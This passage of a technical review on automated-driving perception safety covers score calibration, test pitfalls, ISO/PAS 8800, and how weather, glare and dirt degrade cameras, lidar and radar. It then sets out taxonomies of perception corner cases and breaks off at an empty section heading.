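If the detector could signal when its output was uncertain, the car could slow down or rely more on another sensor. Many detectors compute their confidence scores with a function called *softmax*, which produces positive numbers that add up to 1 over a fixed list of classes. The scores add up to 1 even when no class on the list fits the object, such as a mattress on the motorway. Willers and colleagues cite findings that standard networks are generally overconfident and that networks with a common type of layer can give arbitrarily high scores to inputs far from the training data.

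Suppose a detector gives 1,000 boxes a score of 0.9, and 700 of them contain the object. If the scores were *calibrated*, meaning that they matched the share of correct detections, 900 of the boxes would contain it. The calibration error for this group is 0.2.

Suppose the planning software on a motorway brakes hard if the probability of an obstacle is at least 0.8, and otherwise eases off and waits for more frames. This threshold makes sense if braking hard for nothing is four times as bad as hesitating before a real obstacle that is still some way off. A planner that uses the score as the probability brakes hard for all 1,000 boxes, and 300 of those responses are needless, where its designers expected 100. With the true probability of 0.7, it would have eased off every time.

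Adding a second sensor can make overconfidence worse. Suppose a camera and a radar each report an obstacle with a score of 0.9, their errors are independent, and an obstacle was as likely as not beforehand. Combining the scores gives odds of 81 to 1 (9 × 9) that there is an obstacle, so the planner uses a 1.2% chance that the road is empty. If each sensor is right only 70% of the time, the odds are about 5.4 to 1 and the chance is nearly 16%. That is about 13 times the planner's estimate, whereas with one sensor the true chance would be 3 times the estimate.

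Rescaling the scores so that 0.9 becomes 0.7 corrects them only on average. Suppose 800 of the boxes came from daytime images, with 640 correct, and 200 from night-time images, with 60 correct. The right score is then 0.8 by day and 0.3 at night, so the rescaled 0.7 is too low by day and too high at night. By day, the planner now hesitates before 640 real obstacles when it should brake. Abrecht and colleagues add that calibration gets worse on data unlike the training data, where it is most needed.

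Developers usually sort detections into bins by score, compute the calibration error for each bin, and report either the average or the largest error. According to Willers and colleagues, both results depend heavily on the number of bins. Other methods estimate uncertainty directly, for instance by running the same image several times while randomly switching off parts of the network and measuring how much the outputs differ. A network's estimate of its own uncertainty can fail to generalise, just as its detections can (a later section describes a test of uncertainty thresholds across driving conditions). Correcting scores also doesn't help when the network misses a pedestrian entirely, because a missed pedestrian has no bounding box and therefore no score.

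### Errors that tests conceal

Wrong labels damage both the detector and the test. If annotators made the same mistake in the training and test images, the detector learns the mistake and the test counts it as correct. Labelling guidelines and spot checks help with common mistakes, but about nine times out of ten, a spot check of 500 labels will miss a mistake that affects one label in 5,000.

Test results can also overstate a network's performance because the test images resemble the training images. A 20-second video at ten frames per second contains 200 frames. If a developer randomly assigns 80% of all frames to training, about 160 of these frames end up in the training set and 40 near-copies in the test set. Developers can avoid this by keeping each recording whole and using different places for training and testing. In Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, each city belongs to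 only one part of the data. A subtler leak occurs when developers keep adjusting a network until it does well on the test set. Using a test set that they never see prevents most of this, though they still learn a little about the set from each score. Because labelled data is expensive, developers are strongly tempted to reuse the same test set.

Even a clean test can misrepresent a detector's performance. Willers and colleagues describe a car with automatic emergency braking that travels at 30 km/h and misses a pedestrian 500 metres away. The miss almost certainly doesn't matter, but common metrics count it the same as missing someone directly in front of the car, which makes the detector look worse than it is. Abrecht and colleagues point out that a detector can also look better than it is if the test set contains many large, unobstructed objects, because success on these hides failures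 on harder ones. They also want tests to measure delay, since a correct detection that arrives too late is as useless as a miss.

A better metric would give more weight to road users whom the car could hit and to misses in consecutive frames. The developer would still have to decide what score is good enough. Willers and colleagues conceded that in many cases nobody could derive this threshold analytically, and hoped that standards bodies would settle on suitable values.

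### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to learned components but does not supply those values. According to its introduction, AI has too many applications and changes too fast for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptably low risk. It focuses on how a project should argue that its own component is safe. It also covers components outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance.

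ISO/PAS 8800 proposes a causal model of functional insufficiencies in AI systems and derives safety requirements and countermeasures from it. Under the resulting rules, as restated by Hawkins (2025) in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, each refined requirement on the AI system must trace back to an external safety requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario, or a root cause or influencing factor behind an insufficiency and its triggering conditions. Abbaspour and colleagues note that insufficiencies that emerge in operation also inform the requirements.

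ISO/PAS 8800 gives data its own life cycle, from collection to maintenance. Developers must analyse the data set for insufficiencies, find their root causes and work out whether they could lead to a violation of a safety requirement. They must then write data requirements that prevent or reduce these insufficiencies. A shortage of wheelchair users in the training images therefore belongs in the safety analysis, whereas under ISO 21448 alone it could be left to the data team.

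Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York, applies this to a detector for British stop signs. His list of operating conditions has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. The data must cover every viable combination for every type of sign. If impossible combinations are included, there are 1,728 for each type, or 74,304 for the 43 types in the data, which has about 52,000 images. Heavy rain was too rare in the images, and Hawkins fills the gaps with synthetic ones.

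The images also come from Germany. Hawkins has the signs that don't apply in Britain removed, but the data still lacks British signs that don't appear on German roads. To balance the number of images per class, he merges the rare warnings about particular kinds of wildlife into one class, so the detector can no longer tell them apart. These shortcuts are reasonable in an illustration, but a real project would have to justify each of them.

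*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), a proposal for assessing such systems, raises the more basic objection that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already translated the tolerable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The proposal considers this translation an unsolved problem at Level 3, where the car drives itself but may ask the driver to take over. Hawkins's example supports the objection. It starts from a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, without giving a value for it, and arrives at a requirement to detect signs within 80 metres in 95% of frames.

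### A requirement met only in light haze

Hawkins then tests the detector on images with artificial haze, which stands in for fog. The detector is a YOLO model, a widely used type that finds and classifies objects in one pass. Its *mean average precision*, a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed signs, false detections and box accuracy, must be at least 0.90. The test increases the haze step by step until the score falls below 0.90. The selected model meets the requirement up to a haze setting of 0.5.

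The test gives a clear boundary, but 0.5 is a setting of the image filter, not a visibility in metres. Someone still has to find out what real fog it corresponds to, and whether real fog affects the detector the same way. Hawkins also wants the detector to do at least as well in fog as a competent human driver. The haze curve can't show this without human results for comparison, like those Hu and colleagues collected for frost and blur.

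If an AI system meets its requirements in only part of its *input space*, the range of inputs it may receive, ISO/PAS 8800 requires its developers to report this to the team responsible for the larger system. They also record each known insufficiency with the part of the input space where it occurs. The vehicle team can then exclude dense fog from the ODD, or make another sensor responsible for stop signs when visibility is poor.

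This is probably the most useful addition to ISO 21448, because it turns a weak test result into a condition that the rest of the car can respond to. For this to work, developers must be able to describe the weak region, and the car must be able to recognise it while driving. That is feasible for fog but much harder when a brittle network fails on certain coats in good light, since the developers may have no description to pass on.

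### The planned successor

ISO now lists the 2024 specification as due for revision. A series of full standards will replace it, and the first two projects entered the committee's work programme on 7 October 2026. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts. *Part 2* will set general requirements for any AI technology, which later parts can refine for machine learning. Both scope statements refer to risk from "AI errors", whereas the 2024 specification uses the terms output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors, so the vocabulary may change.

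The same committee is also preparing two technical reports, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. DIN lists 2 June 2026 as the start of work on both. The second could address the missing thresholds, but neither project entry describes the report's content beyond its title.

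## Conditions that degrade cameras, lidar and radar

Many perception problems start before the neural network receives any data, and physics predicts a good number of them. By contrast, a developer has to run the network to find out which coats or advertisements confuse it. A camera collects sunlight or lamplight reflected from the scene. Lidar sends out pulses of laser light and radar sends out radio waves, and both measure distance from the echo. *CV-HAZOP*, a checklist of computer vision hazards by Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, follows the light from its source through the air to the object, then to the lens, the sensor electronics and the software. It assigns each hazard to the place where information is first lost. The remedy depends largely on that place, so a washer jet can clear mud off a lens, but nothing on the car can clear fog. The same approach works for lidar and radar.

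### Cameras

A low sun ahead of the camera affects both the lens and the image sensor. Direct sunlight reflects between the lens's glass surfaces and spreads stray light over the image. Pixels around the sun *saturate*, meaning that they hold as much charge as they can and more light no longer changes their value. Software cannot recover a cyclist in that area because the image contains no trace of them.

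A camera sets its exposure time from the frames it has just taken, so the exposure is long in a dark tunnel. The tunnel exit then saturates and appears as a white patch, which may hide a queue of stationary cars just beyond it until the camera adjusts. To reduce this problem, many automotive cameras combine long and short exposures into one image, although an object that moves between the exposures can appear doubled or smeared.

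Noise limits cameras in darkness. Photons arrive at random, so the count at a pixel that collects N photons on average varies by about √N from frame to frame. This variation is 1% of the signal at 10,000 photons but 10% at 100, which can exceed the difference in brightness between a dark coat and a dark hedge. A longer exposure collects more light, but a car at 50 km/h moves 14 centimetres in 10 milliseconds, so nearby objects blur.

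Many LED lamps flicker too fast for people to notice, but a camera can capture them while they are dark. If a traffic light flashes 100 times a second and is lit for 2 of every 10 milliseconds, a daytime exposure of 1 millisecond falls entirely within the dark phase 70% of the time. A camera that takes exactly ten frames per second catches the lamp at the same point of its cycle in every frame, because the 100 milliseconds between frames span exactly ten flashes. A red light can therefore be missing from five frames in a row, and an average error rate per frame does not show that the misses were consecutive.

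Dirt on the lens is too close to be in focus, so a speck of mud dims and blurs a whole region of the image instead of leaving a sharp dark spot. A water droplet acts as an extra lens that bends light from elsewhere into the affected region. Dust on the image sensor behind the lens leaves dark spots. Possenti and colleagues describe these spots as static, which should make them easier for software to recognise.

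Fog acts in the air between the object and the camera. It removes light coming from the object and adds scattered daylight, so that contrast falls exponentially with distance:

C(d) = C₀ · e^(−βd)

In fog, an object's contrast against the horizon sky falls with distance as C(d) = C₀e^(−βd), where d is the distance from the camera in metres and C₀ is the object's contrast close up. The *extinction coefficient* β is the rate at which fog removes light per metre of path. A common definition of visibility, V, is the distance at which contrast has fallen to 2% of C₀. Solving e^(−βV) = 0.02 gives β = 3.91/V, so fog with a visibility of 100 metres has a β of about 0.039 per metre. In that fog, an object 60 metres away keeps about 10% of its close-up contrast, because e^(−0.039 × 60) ≈ 0.10.

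Another definition in use sets the threshold at 5%. For the same stated visibility of 100 metres, β is then 0.030, and 17% of the contrast remains at 60 metres. Anyone who reports a fog test therefore has to state which definition they used. The formula also shows that, to convert Hawkins's haze setting into a visibility in metres, a developer would need a filter that applies the loss according to the real distance of each object in the picture.

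### Lidar

A lidar's light crosses the fog twice. For a matt surface larger than the laser beam, the received power is

Pᵣ = Pₜ · ρ · cos θ · η · A / (π · R²) · e^(−2αR)

Pₜ is the power the laser emits, and ρ is the share of the light the surface reflects, between 0 and 1. θ is the angle between the beam and a line perpendicular to the surface. A is the area of the receiving lens, η is the share of light that gets through the sensor's optics, R is the distance to the object, and α is the extinction coefficient at the laser's wavelength. The exponent contains a 2 because the light travels the distance R twice, to the object and back.

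If α is also 0.039 per metre for the laser, the echo from an object at 60 metres has about 1% of its clear-air power, the square of the camera's 10%. Using the same α for both sensors is reasonable in fog, because the droplets are much larger than the wavelengths of visible light and of the laser. It is less reasonable in haze, because the finer particles let the laser's near-infrared light through more easily than visible light.

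A lidar may have plenty of power to spare at 60 metres, so these percentages don't mean it is ten times worse than a camera in fog. Comparing ranges is more useful. Suppose a lidar can barely detect a certain car at 200 metres in clear air. In this fog, the echo from that car falls to the same minimum strength at about 41 metres. With the reaction time and brakes from the earlier stopping-distance example, the car carrying the lidar could stop within that distance from about 70 km/h, or from about 58 km/h if the fog has left the road wet.

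Droplets in fog, rain and spray also reflect part of the pulse, and may appear as points in the lidar's output. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) models three lidar disturbances, including reflections from raindrops. Spray behind a lorry can be harder to filter out than rain because it forms a dense cloud that moves at the speed of traffic.

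In *Benchmarking LiDAR Sensors for Development and Evaluation of Automotive Perception*, Schalling, Ljungberg and Mohan (2019) reviewed the literature and found 14 conditions, reported in 24 publications, under which lidar performs much worse than expected. Rain, fog and snow were reported most often. An expert at the lorry maker Scania agreed that the unpredictable noise from precipitation was especially important. Some other effects are more regular. In one experiment they cite, the reflectivity of a surface fell by around 10% when it was wet. According to the lidar equation, that would shorten the maximum range in clear air by only about 5%, whereas the fog in the example shortens it by 80%.

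A film of water on asphalt can make the road surface disappear from lidar data. The laser meets the road at a shallow angle, and a smooth film reflects much of the light forward, away from the sensor. Polished metal and glass have a similar effect. If the deflected pulse hits a second object and returns by the same route, the lidar places that object behind the reflecting surface, where its mirror image would be. Dark paint returns less light. If a lidar can detect a car with 50% reflectivity at up to 200 metres in clear air, it can detect one with 5% reflectivity only up to about 63 metres.

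Road signs and number plates can return too much light to a lidar. Their *retroreflective* coating sends light straight back to its source, and the echo can be hundreds of times stronger than one from a matt surface. The light then spills into neighbouring detector elements, an effect called *blooming*, and the sign appears larger than it is. The false points may make an open gap look blocked or hide a person standing next to the sign. A stronger laser would help in fog but makes blooming worse.

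Sunlight and other cars' lidars add noise at the detector. Lidar performance also depends on wavelength. Schalling and colleagues cite a finding that 95% of lidar sensors on the market used 905 nanometres, while more expensive sensors at 1,550 nanometres were more robust in rain. Water absorbs more light at the longer wavelength, so the advantage probably comes from the stronger pulses that eye-safety limits permit at that wavelength.

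### Radar

Car radars transmit at around 77 gigahertz, which corresponds to a wavelength of about 4 millimetres. Fog droplets are hundreds of times smaller and barely disturb such waves. What limits a radar in clear air is distance:

Pᵣ = Pₜ · G² · λ² · σ / ((4π)³ · R⁴)

Pᵣ, Pₜ and R again stand for received power, transmitted power and distance, and λ is the wavelength. The antenna gain G measures how strongly the antenna concentrates power towards the object, compared with one that radiates equally in all directions. The *radar cross-section* σ is an area that measures how strong an echo the object returns. Received power falls with the fourth power of distance because the wave spreads out on its way to the object and the echo spreads out on its way back. Doubling the distance therefore reduces the received power to a sixteenth. A lidar beam is so narrow that the whole pulse usually hits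 the object, which leaves only the spreading of the echo.

Pedestrians and two-wheelers have a much smaller radar cross-section than cars (Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021, *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception*). If a person's cross-section is a hundredth of a car's, a radar that detects the car at 160 metres detects the person at about 51 metres. A car's echo is also weaker when the radar faces it at an oblique angle than when it faces the front, rear or side squarely.

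Stationary objects are a harder problem, mostly because of the software. A radar uses the Doppler effect, the change in frequency caused by motion, to measure how fast an object approaches. A stopped lorry approaches at the car's own speed, and so do bridges, sign gantries and manhole covers. Radars usually have a narrow vertical field of view and measure height poorly, so the software can't easily distinguish a lorry from a bridge. To avoid braking for bridges, developers often program the software to discard stationary echoes, especially from objects that the radar has not previously tracked in motion. If it discards the echo from a stopped lorry, the braking system doesn't respond to the lorry even though the radar detected it.

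Scholtes and Eckstein found both kinds of error in practice. Volvo stated in its manual that its cruise control could not detect slow or standing vehicles. Tesla warned in its manual that the system might not respond to stationary vehicles, especially above 80 km/h and when the car ahead changes lane and reveals one. To study false alarms, the driver-assistance company comma.ai examined ten automatic emergency brakings in which the human driver had not intervened. Overhead structures triggered two of them, and a plastic container and a metal plate on the road triggered two more. Ten events are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a developer who stops discarding stationary echoes will have to deal with false alarms.

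*Multipath* errors occur when a radar wave bounces off a guard rail, a tunnel wall or the road on its way to or from an object. The radar calculates position from the path length and direction of arrival, so it reports a ghost where there is nothing. Long structures such as guard rails produce ghosts that persist over many measurements, so software that waits for several consistent detections doesn't remove them. Guard rail posts can also produce steady echoes that look like a vehicle travelling alongside. Multipath can also be useful, because waves that bounce between the road and the underside of the car ahead can reveal a vehicle in front of it that a camera can't see.

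Interference from other cars' radars can reduce a radar's sensitivity or create false objects. If another radar's signal changes frequency in a different pattern from the radar's own, it raises the noise level and hides weak reflectors such as pedestrians. If the patterns happen to match, the signal looks like an echo. Accounts of how likely false objects are seem to conflict. Scholtes and Eckstein cite a handbook according to which interference mostly reduces sensitivity and is unlikely to create false objects, while Possenti and colleagues write that it generates false targets. Both effects should be more common in cities, where many cars with several radars each stand close together and face in different directions.

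Rain affects radar more than fog does because raindrops are close in size to the radar's wavelength. Suppose heavy rain weakens the signal by 10 decibels per kilometre, a plausible value at this frequency. Over the 200-metre round trip to an object 100 metres away, the signal loses 2 decibels, so the echo has 63% of the power it would have in dry weather. A radar with a dry-weather range of 150 metres would still reach about 129 metres. Water on the radar's cover can also focus the beam in an unwanted way. Scholtes and Eckstein cite a study in which a cover of ice had no impact, but Possenti and colleagues list snow and ice among the conditions that impair all three sensors. Liquid water probably explains much of the difference, because it affects radar waves far more than ice does and melting snow contains plenty of it.

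### Conditions that affect several sensors at once

Engineers combine sensors so that one can compensate for another. For some conditions this works well, and for others much less so:

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Noise and blur | Little effect | Little effect |
| Low sun | Stray light, saturation | More noise | Little effect |
| Dense fog | Low contrast | Short range, false points | Little effect |
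| Heavy rain | Low contrast, droplets on the lens | Shorter range, false points | Somewhat shorter range |
| Mud or wet snow on the sensors | Blurred or blocked view | Weak or missing echoes | Weaker echoes |

Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss an obstacle in 0.5% of encounters in clear air and in 60% of encounters in dense fog, and that 1% of all encounters happen in fog. Each sensor then misses about 1.1% overall. If their errors are independent in any given weather, both sensors miss the same obstacle about once in 276 encounters, and nearly all of these joint misses happen in fog. Multiplying the two overall rates would give about once in 8,300, which is far too low because fog degrades both sensors at once. In ISO 21448 terms, fog is a single triggering condition that activates both parts of a multiple-point insufficiency.

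Adding a radar that misses 2% of obstacles in any weather would reduce the joint misses to about 1 in 13,800. But if the obstacle is a stopped lorry and the software discards stationary echoes, the radar doesn't help, and the rate for such obstacles goes back to 1 in 276. Besides checking whether a radar works in fog, the developer therefore has to check whether it detects the particular objects that the other sensors miss there, and whether the software keeps those detections.

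Heavy rain can reduce the range of cameras, lidar and radar, and it also lengthens the braking distance. Adding another sensor that rain also affects can't make up for the lost range, so the developer may have to make the car slow down.

Dirt and wear can affect several sensors for weeks rather than minutes. In *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation*, a study for the US road-safety regulator, Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues (2025) tested such degradation at three levels of severity. They prepared sandblasted, tinted and shellac-coated acrylic for the optical sensors, and plastic panels with materials such as blacktop, epoxy and spruce needles for radar. They then used degraded and undegraded cameras, lidars and radars while driving towards a target vehicle. Road grime and improper repairs significantly reduced the sensors' range and the number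 of points they returned.

At the level of the whole car, the results ranged from no impact to worse performance to a shutdown of the assistance function, depending partly on the car's signal processing and redundancy. The driver can at least notice a shutdown. A result of "no impact" is ambiguous, because the remaining sensors may be compensating for the degraded one. Possenti and colleagues point out that methods for combining sensors can mask degradation without identifying the faulty sensor. A car with a dirty lidar could therefore drive normally for weeks, until fog also degrades the camera and the car can no longer perceive its surroundings.

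Tests can miss this if they degrade one sensor at a time. Possenti and colleagues have released software that adds synthetic faults to recorded data, with 41 routines for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. It processes the three data streams independently. A tester who wants to reproduce one rainstorm has to apply it to all three at the same moment and with matching severity, and the four severity levels from "mild" to "extreme" don't by themselves guarantee a match. (A later section covers how far simulated sensor data can stand in for real data.)

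### Catalogues of conditions

Several groups have collected such conditions so that analysts don't have to start from nothing.

| Catalogue | Arrangement | Size | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annexes of ISO/PAS 21448 (2019) | Examples of triggering events and of aspects to test | Not meant to be complete | Standards committee |
| Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association | By sensor, then by effect on the signal | 11 models: 5 radar, 3 lidar, 3 camera | Car industry |
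| Zendel and colleagues | By place along the path of the light | 947 entries in the first version | Computer-vision experts |
| Scholtes and Eckstein | By layer of the surroundings, plus a level for the sensor | 16 groups | Literature, road tests, manuals, standards |
| Possenti and colleagues | By root cause, in five categories | 94 fault routines | Literature, plus combinations devised on paper |

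The Japanese framework models physical effects, and one effect can cover many circumstances, so the length of its list is not comparable with that of a list of circumstances. Its model of camera saturation, for example, would seem to fit both a low sun and a tunnel exit, which a list of circumstances would enter separately. Three of its radar models concern the ratio of wanted to unwanted signal, one for reflections from the road surface, one for variation in the elevation angle and one for structures. Modelling effects keeps the list short and helps testers derive measurable scenarios from it, but somebody has to work out which real situations produce each effect.

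The framework's safety evaluation also covers only reasonably foreseeable and preventable events, a principle it takes from the United Nations forum on vehicle regulations. This excludes unknown hazardous scenarios almost by definition. The framework's terms differ from those in ISO 21448. A "trigger condition" in the Japanese text begins when the risk has materialised and directly affects the driving task, whereas an ISO 21448 triggering condition comes earlier in the chain of events. ISO 34502, an international standard for scenario-based safety evaluation, treats perception separately from traffic and vehicle control, as the Japanese framework does.

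CV-HAZOP, at the other extreme, took nine experts a year, according to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger. The experts went through 884 combinations of a property, such as the transparency of the air, and a deviation, such as "less". Some combinations yielded several entries and others none. The list has grown since. Hu and colleagues started from 1,470 entries and kept 954 as relevant to safety and to changes in the image, while Zendel (2023), in *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*, puts the total at over 1,000. The count depends a good deal on how finely the experts divide similar hazards.

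Zendel and colleagues marked hazards in existing test images and ran six *stereo-matching* programs, which estimate depth from two cameras. The programs performed clearly worse at the hazards than on average. This is some evidence that the list's entries matter for stereo matching, but a learned pedestrian detector may have different weaknesses.

The ISO annexes are the least detailed of the five. Scholtes and Eckstein judged the 2019 document rather unspecific about environmental conditions and often reliant on examples, such as a test with a metal bridge. Hoss and colleagues add that it lists aspects to consider in perception tests but does not specify how to carry out the tests. The radar categorisation is far more specific, and an analyst with a large set of recordings can use its layers to examine roadside structures alone, for example. However, it covers only factors already known from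 existing radars, and the list is expected to grow as radars become able to classify objects.

Most of these lists make it easy to overlook conditions that affect several sensors at once. CV-HAZOP covers cameras, the radar categorisation covers radar, and the Japanese framework models each sensor's disturbances separately. An analyst who uses them has to notice that an entry about contrast in one list and an entry about signal loss in another can both be caused by the same fog. The taxonomy by Possenti and colleagues names the affected sensors for every entry, so it is the better starting point for checking redundancy, but an analyst must still work out which entries matter for a particular vehicle.

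## Classifying corner cases in visual perception

Researchers who work on camera perception often start from what is unusual about an image or a situation, whereas most catalogues of sensor conditions start from a physical cause, such as fog or a dirty lens. These researchers use the term *corner case* for a rare or unusual input that a perception system may handle badly, but they don't agree on its exact meaning. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2019) requires a relevant object in a relevant location that the software could not predict. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021) applies the term to data that are infrequent or represent a critical situation, even if only one of these is true. *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2022) uses "corner case" and "anomaly" interchangeably.

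### The five levels

In *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021) sort corner cases into five levels they had introduced a year earlier, ordered by how hard each should be to detect in theory. For each level, they give driving examples and suggest what kind of software could detect them.

*Pixel-level* corner cases occur when the camera records the scene badly, such as when a car turns west at sunset and the sun dazzles its camera. Breitenstein and colleagues call this a global outlier because it affects much of the image, whereas a dead pixel or a leaf on the windscreen is a local outlier. A network can learn to recognise dazzled images from examples because these images don't vary much. Software can find dead pixels by using the motion of the scene to predict where each patch of the image should appear next, since a dead pixel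 stays in place instead of moving as predicted.

At the *domain level*, the world looks different but objects keep the same meaning. For example, a car from continental Europe leaves the Channel Tunnel in Britain, where traffic drives on the left. Software can detect such a change by measuring the distance between the network's internal features for the new images and those for the training images.

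An *object-level* corner case is a kind of object that was missing from the training data, such as a bear in a residential street. One type of detector estimates the network's uncertainty at each pixel. Another redraws the image from the network's labels and compares the result with the original. The bear should show up as a mismatch. Breitenstein and colleagues advise against training these detectors on pictures of strange objects, because the detectors would then find only similar objects.

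At the *scene level*, the objects are familiar but their location or number is not. A storm may have blown a tree onto the road, or a demonstration may fill the street. Software can detect the crowd by counting people and comparing the count with a threshold, but it needs some knowledge of where trees normally stand to detect that the tree is out of place.

*Scenario-level* corner cases develop over several frames. An anomalous scenario is unfamiliar and dangerous, such as a person stepping out from behind a parked construction trailer. A novel scenario is unfamiliar but harmless, as joining a motorway can be. A risky scenario is familiar but still dangerous, such as overtaking a cyclist. For all three, Breitenstein and colleagues recommend software that predicts the next frame and compares it with the one the camera records. This could work for the person behind the trailer, but it seems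 poorly suited to risky scenarios, because a network trained on many examples of cars overtaking cyclists should predict the next frame quite well.

Breitenstein and colleagues based these suggestions on the literature and ran no experiments. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025), Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann later tested several detectors at the domain level. They trained networks on Cityscapes and checked whether the detectors could distinguish its images from photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Given one image of each kind, a method that measures distance in the network's features ranked the adverse image as more unusual 99.9% of the time, although it may partly have been responding to a different camera. Averaging the uncertainty over all pixels gave the correct ranking 30% of the time for one network and 45% for another, which is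 worse than the 50% expected from guessing. A network's uncertainty may therefore help to find unusual objects but be useless for detecting adverse conditions such as snow.

### Lidar, radar and the network itself

*An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (Heidecker, Breitenstein et al., 2021) extended the taxonomy to lidar and radar. It grouped the levels into layers and replaced the pixel level with a hardware level and a physical level. The examples below come from its table as reproduced in *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner, 2022), which uses the levels to write scenarios for a driving simulator.

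| Layer | Level | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Hardware | Dead pixel | Broken mirror | Low voltage |
| Sensor | Physical | Dirt on the lens | Black cars disappear | Interference |
| Content | Domain | Move from Europe to the US | Different shape of road markings | Rain or snow |
| Content | Object | Animal | Dust cloud | Lost objects |
| Content | Scene | People on a billboard | Sweeper cleaning the pavement | Demonstration |

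A temporal layer contains the scenario level, with examples such as a person breaking a traffic rule.

The split between hardware and physical causes matters for safety analysis because different standards cover them. A dead pixel or a broken mirror is a fault, so it falls under ISO 26262. A black car that returns too little light to an intact lidar falls under ISO 21448. Both count as corner cases, so an analyst who adopts a list of corner cases has to separate them.

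Heidecker and colleagues also added a *method layer* for corner cases caused by the network itself, for example by its architecture or gaps in what it has learned. The picture of the monkey with the guitar would fit here, as would images altered to mislead a network. A person or another network may have no difficulty with such an image.

### Corner cases relative to a training set

Schmidt and colleagues, two of whom worked at BMW, object that the older categories are based on what people find difficult and ignore what the training data cover. Their best example is the traffic jam, which Breitenstein and colleagues list as a scene-level anomaly. Schmidt and colleagues say that existing Level 3 systems from BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams, so a jam should be ordinary for the networks in those cars. *Corner Cases in Data-Driven Automated Driving* (2023) also classifies causes from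 the network's perspective, according to the data available during development.

Under Schmidt and colleagues' definition, an image x with label y is a corner case if

P(x, y) ≈ 0,

where P is the distribution of images and labels in the training data. The corner case is *semantic* if an object and its label are new but the image as a whole looks familiar, like a bear in an ordinary street. It is *co-variate* if the labels are familiar but the whole image looks different, like the same street in fog.

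The older levels can still serve as descriptions. Schmidt and colleagues treat the pixel and domain levels as co-variate and the object and scene levels mostly as semantic. The scenario level fits this division only partly, because it can depend on information that a single image doesn't contain. For example, a careful driver slows down beside parked cars because a child might run out.

The new definition has its own difficulties. Photographs contain so many pixels that almost any new one has a probability near zero. Schmidt and colleagues therefore estimate density from a network's features, so the result depends on which network they use. They criticise an earlier definition, which weights errors by their relevance to the driving task, partly because it also depends on a model. They also hold that a condition stops being a corner case once the training data include it, but a detector can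 still miss wheelchair users if they make up only one in 1,000 pedestrians in the data.

An experiment with artificial fog gives some support to the idea that unfamiliar images are also the ones that harm perception. When Schmidt and colleagues raised the fog's extinction coefficient from 0.005 to 0.02 per metre, one network's segmentation score, which measures how well its labelled regions overlap with the true ones, fell from 76% to 68%. Over the same range, the share of pairs in which the corner-case detector ranked the foggier image as more unusual rose from 68% to 98.5%. The detector was therefore least reliable in the fog that reduced the segmentation score least. However, they tested only three densities, and the thickest was about half as dense as the fog in the earlier lidar example.

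### One pedestrian at several levels

Suppose a person in a dark bear costume walks out from behind a parked van at dusk during carnival, while the headlights of an oncoming car dazzle the camera. The glare is a pixel-level corner case. Dusk is a domain-level corner case if most of the training images show daylight. The costume is an object-level corner case if the training data contain no such costumes. If the network was trained to recognize bears and classifies the person as one, the corner case is at the scene level, because a bear is a familiar object in an unusual place. The person's sudden appearance from behind the van is an anomalous scenario.

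The dark fur may also return too little laser light to a lidar sensor, which Heidecker and colleagues would place at the physical level. Schmidt and colleagues would classify the image as both semantic and co-variate, unless the training data included carnival costumes at dusk.

Each label suggests a different remedy. The developer could use a camera that copes better with glare, collect images at dusk, tell annotators to label people in costumes as pedestrians, or make the car slow down beside parked vans. The labels don't show which of these would prevent a collision. To find out, the developer has to vary one element at a time. Suppose the detector finds 97% of ordinary pedestrians at dusk and 96% of people in costumes at noon, but only 55% of people in costumes at dusk. Testing each level separately would miss this weakness.

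Schmidt and colleagues tested a similar combination by adding fog to photographs of small obstacles on the road. They set two networks to flag 95% of obstacle pixels and measured the share of other pixels flagged by mistake. In the lightest fog, this false-alarm rate rose from 26% to 45% for one network but fell slightly, from 17% to 16%, for the other. The effect of the same combination can therefore depend heavily on the network.

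### Why a corner case may not be a triggering condition

A corner case is unusual, either to people or compared with the training data. A triggering condition has to contribute to hazardous behaviour, however common it is. Unusualness and danger do not always occur together, since Breitenstein and colleagues' scenario types include novel scenarios, which are unfamiliar but harmless, and risky ones, which are familiar but dangerous.

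Low sun occurs on most clear evenings, and a developer can easily collect thousands of images of it, but it can still trigger a failure if it saturates the image and hides a cyclist. Conversely, a car may handle a strange object well even if its camera network has no class for it. If the lidar detects a sofa on the motorway as a solid obstacle and the car stops in time, the sofa hasn't triggered anything hazardous. Schmidt and colleagues show two networks that mark a bear and a frisbee as unknown objects, although a few selected pictures don't show how often this works.

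Rare conditions can also contribute little to the total risk. Suppose 2% of encounters with pedestrians happen in low sun, and the detector misses one in 500 of those pedestrians. It misses half of all people in bear costumes, but only one encounter in a million involves such a costume. The low sun then accounts for 80 times as many missed pedestrians as the costumes. *What Does Really Count* (2023) partly addresses this problem by weighting corner cases according to their relevance when it scores a segmentation network. A SOTIF analyst can use a list of corner cases as a source of potential triggering conditions, but has to add the ordinary conditions that the list omits.

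### What corner-case benchmarks measured

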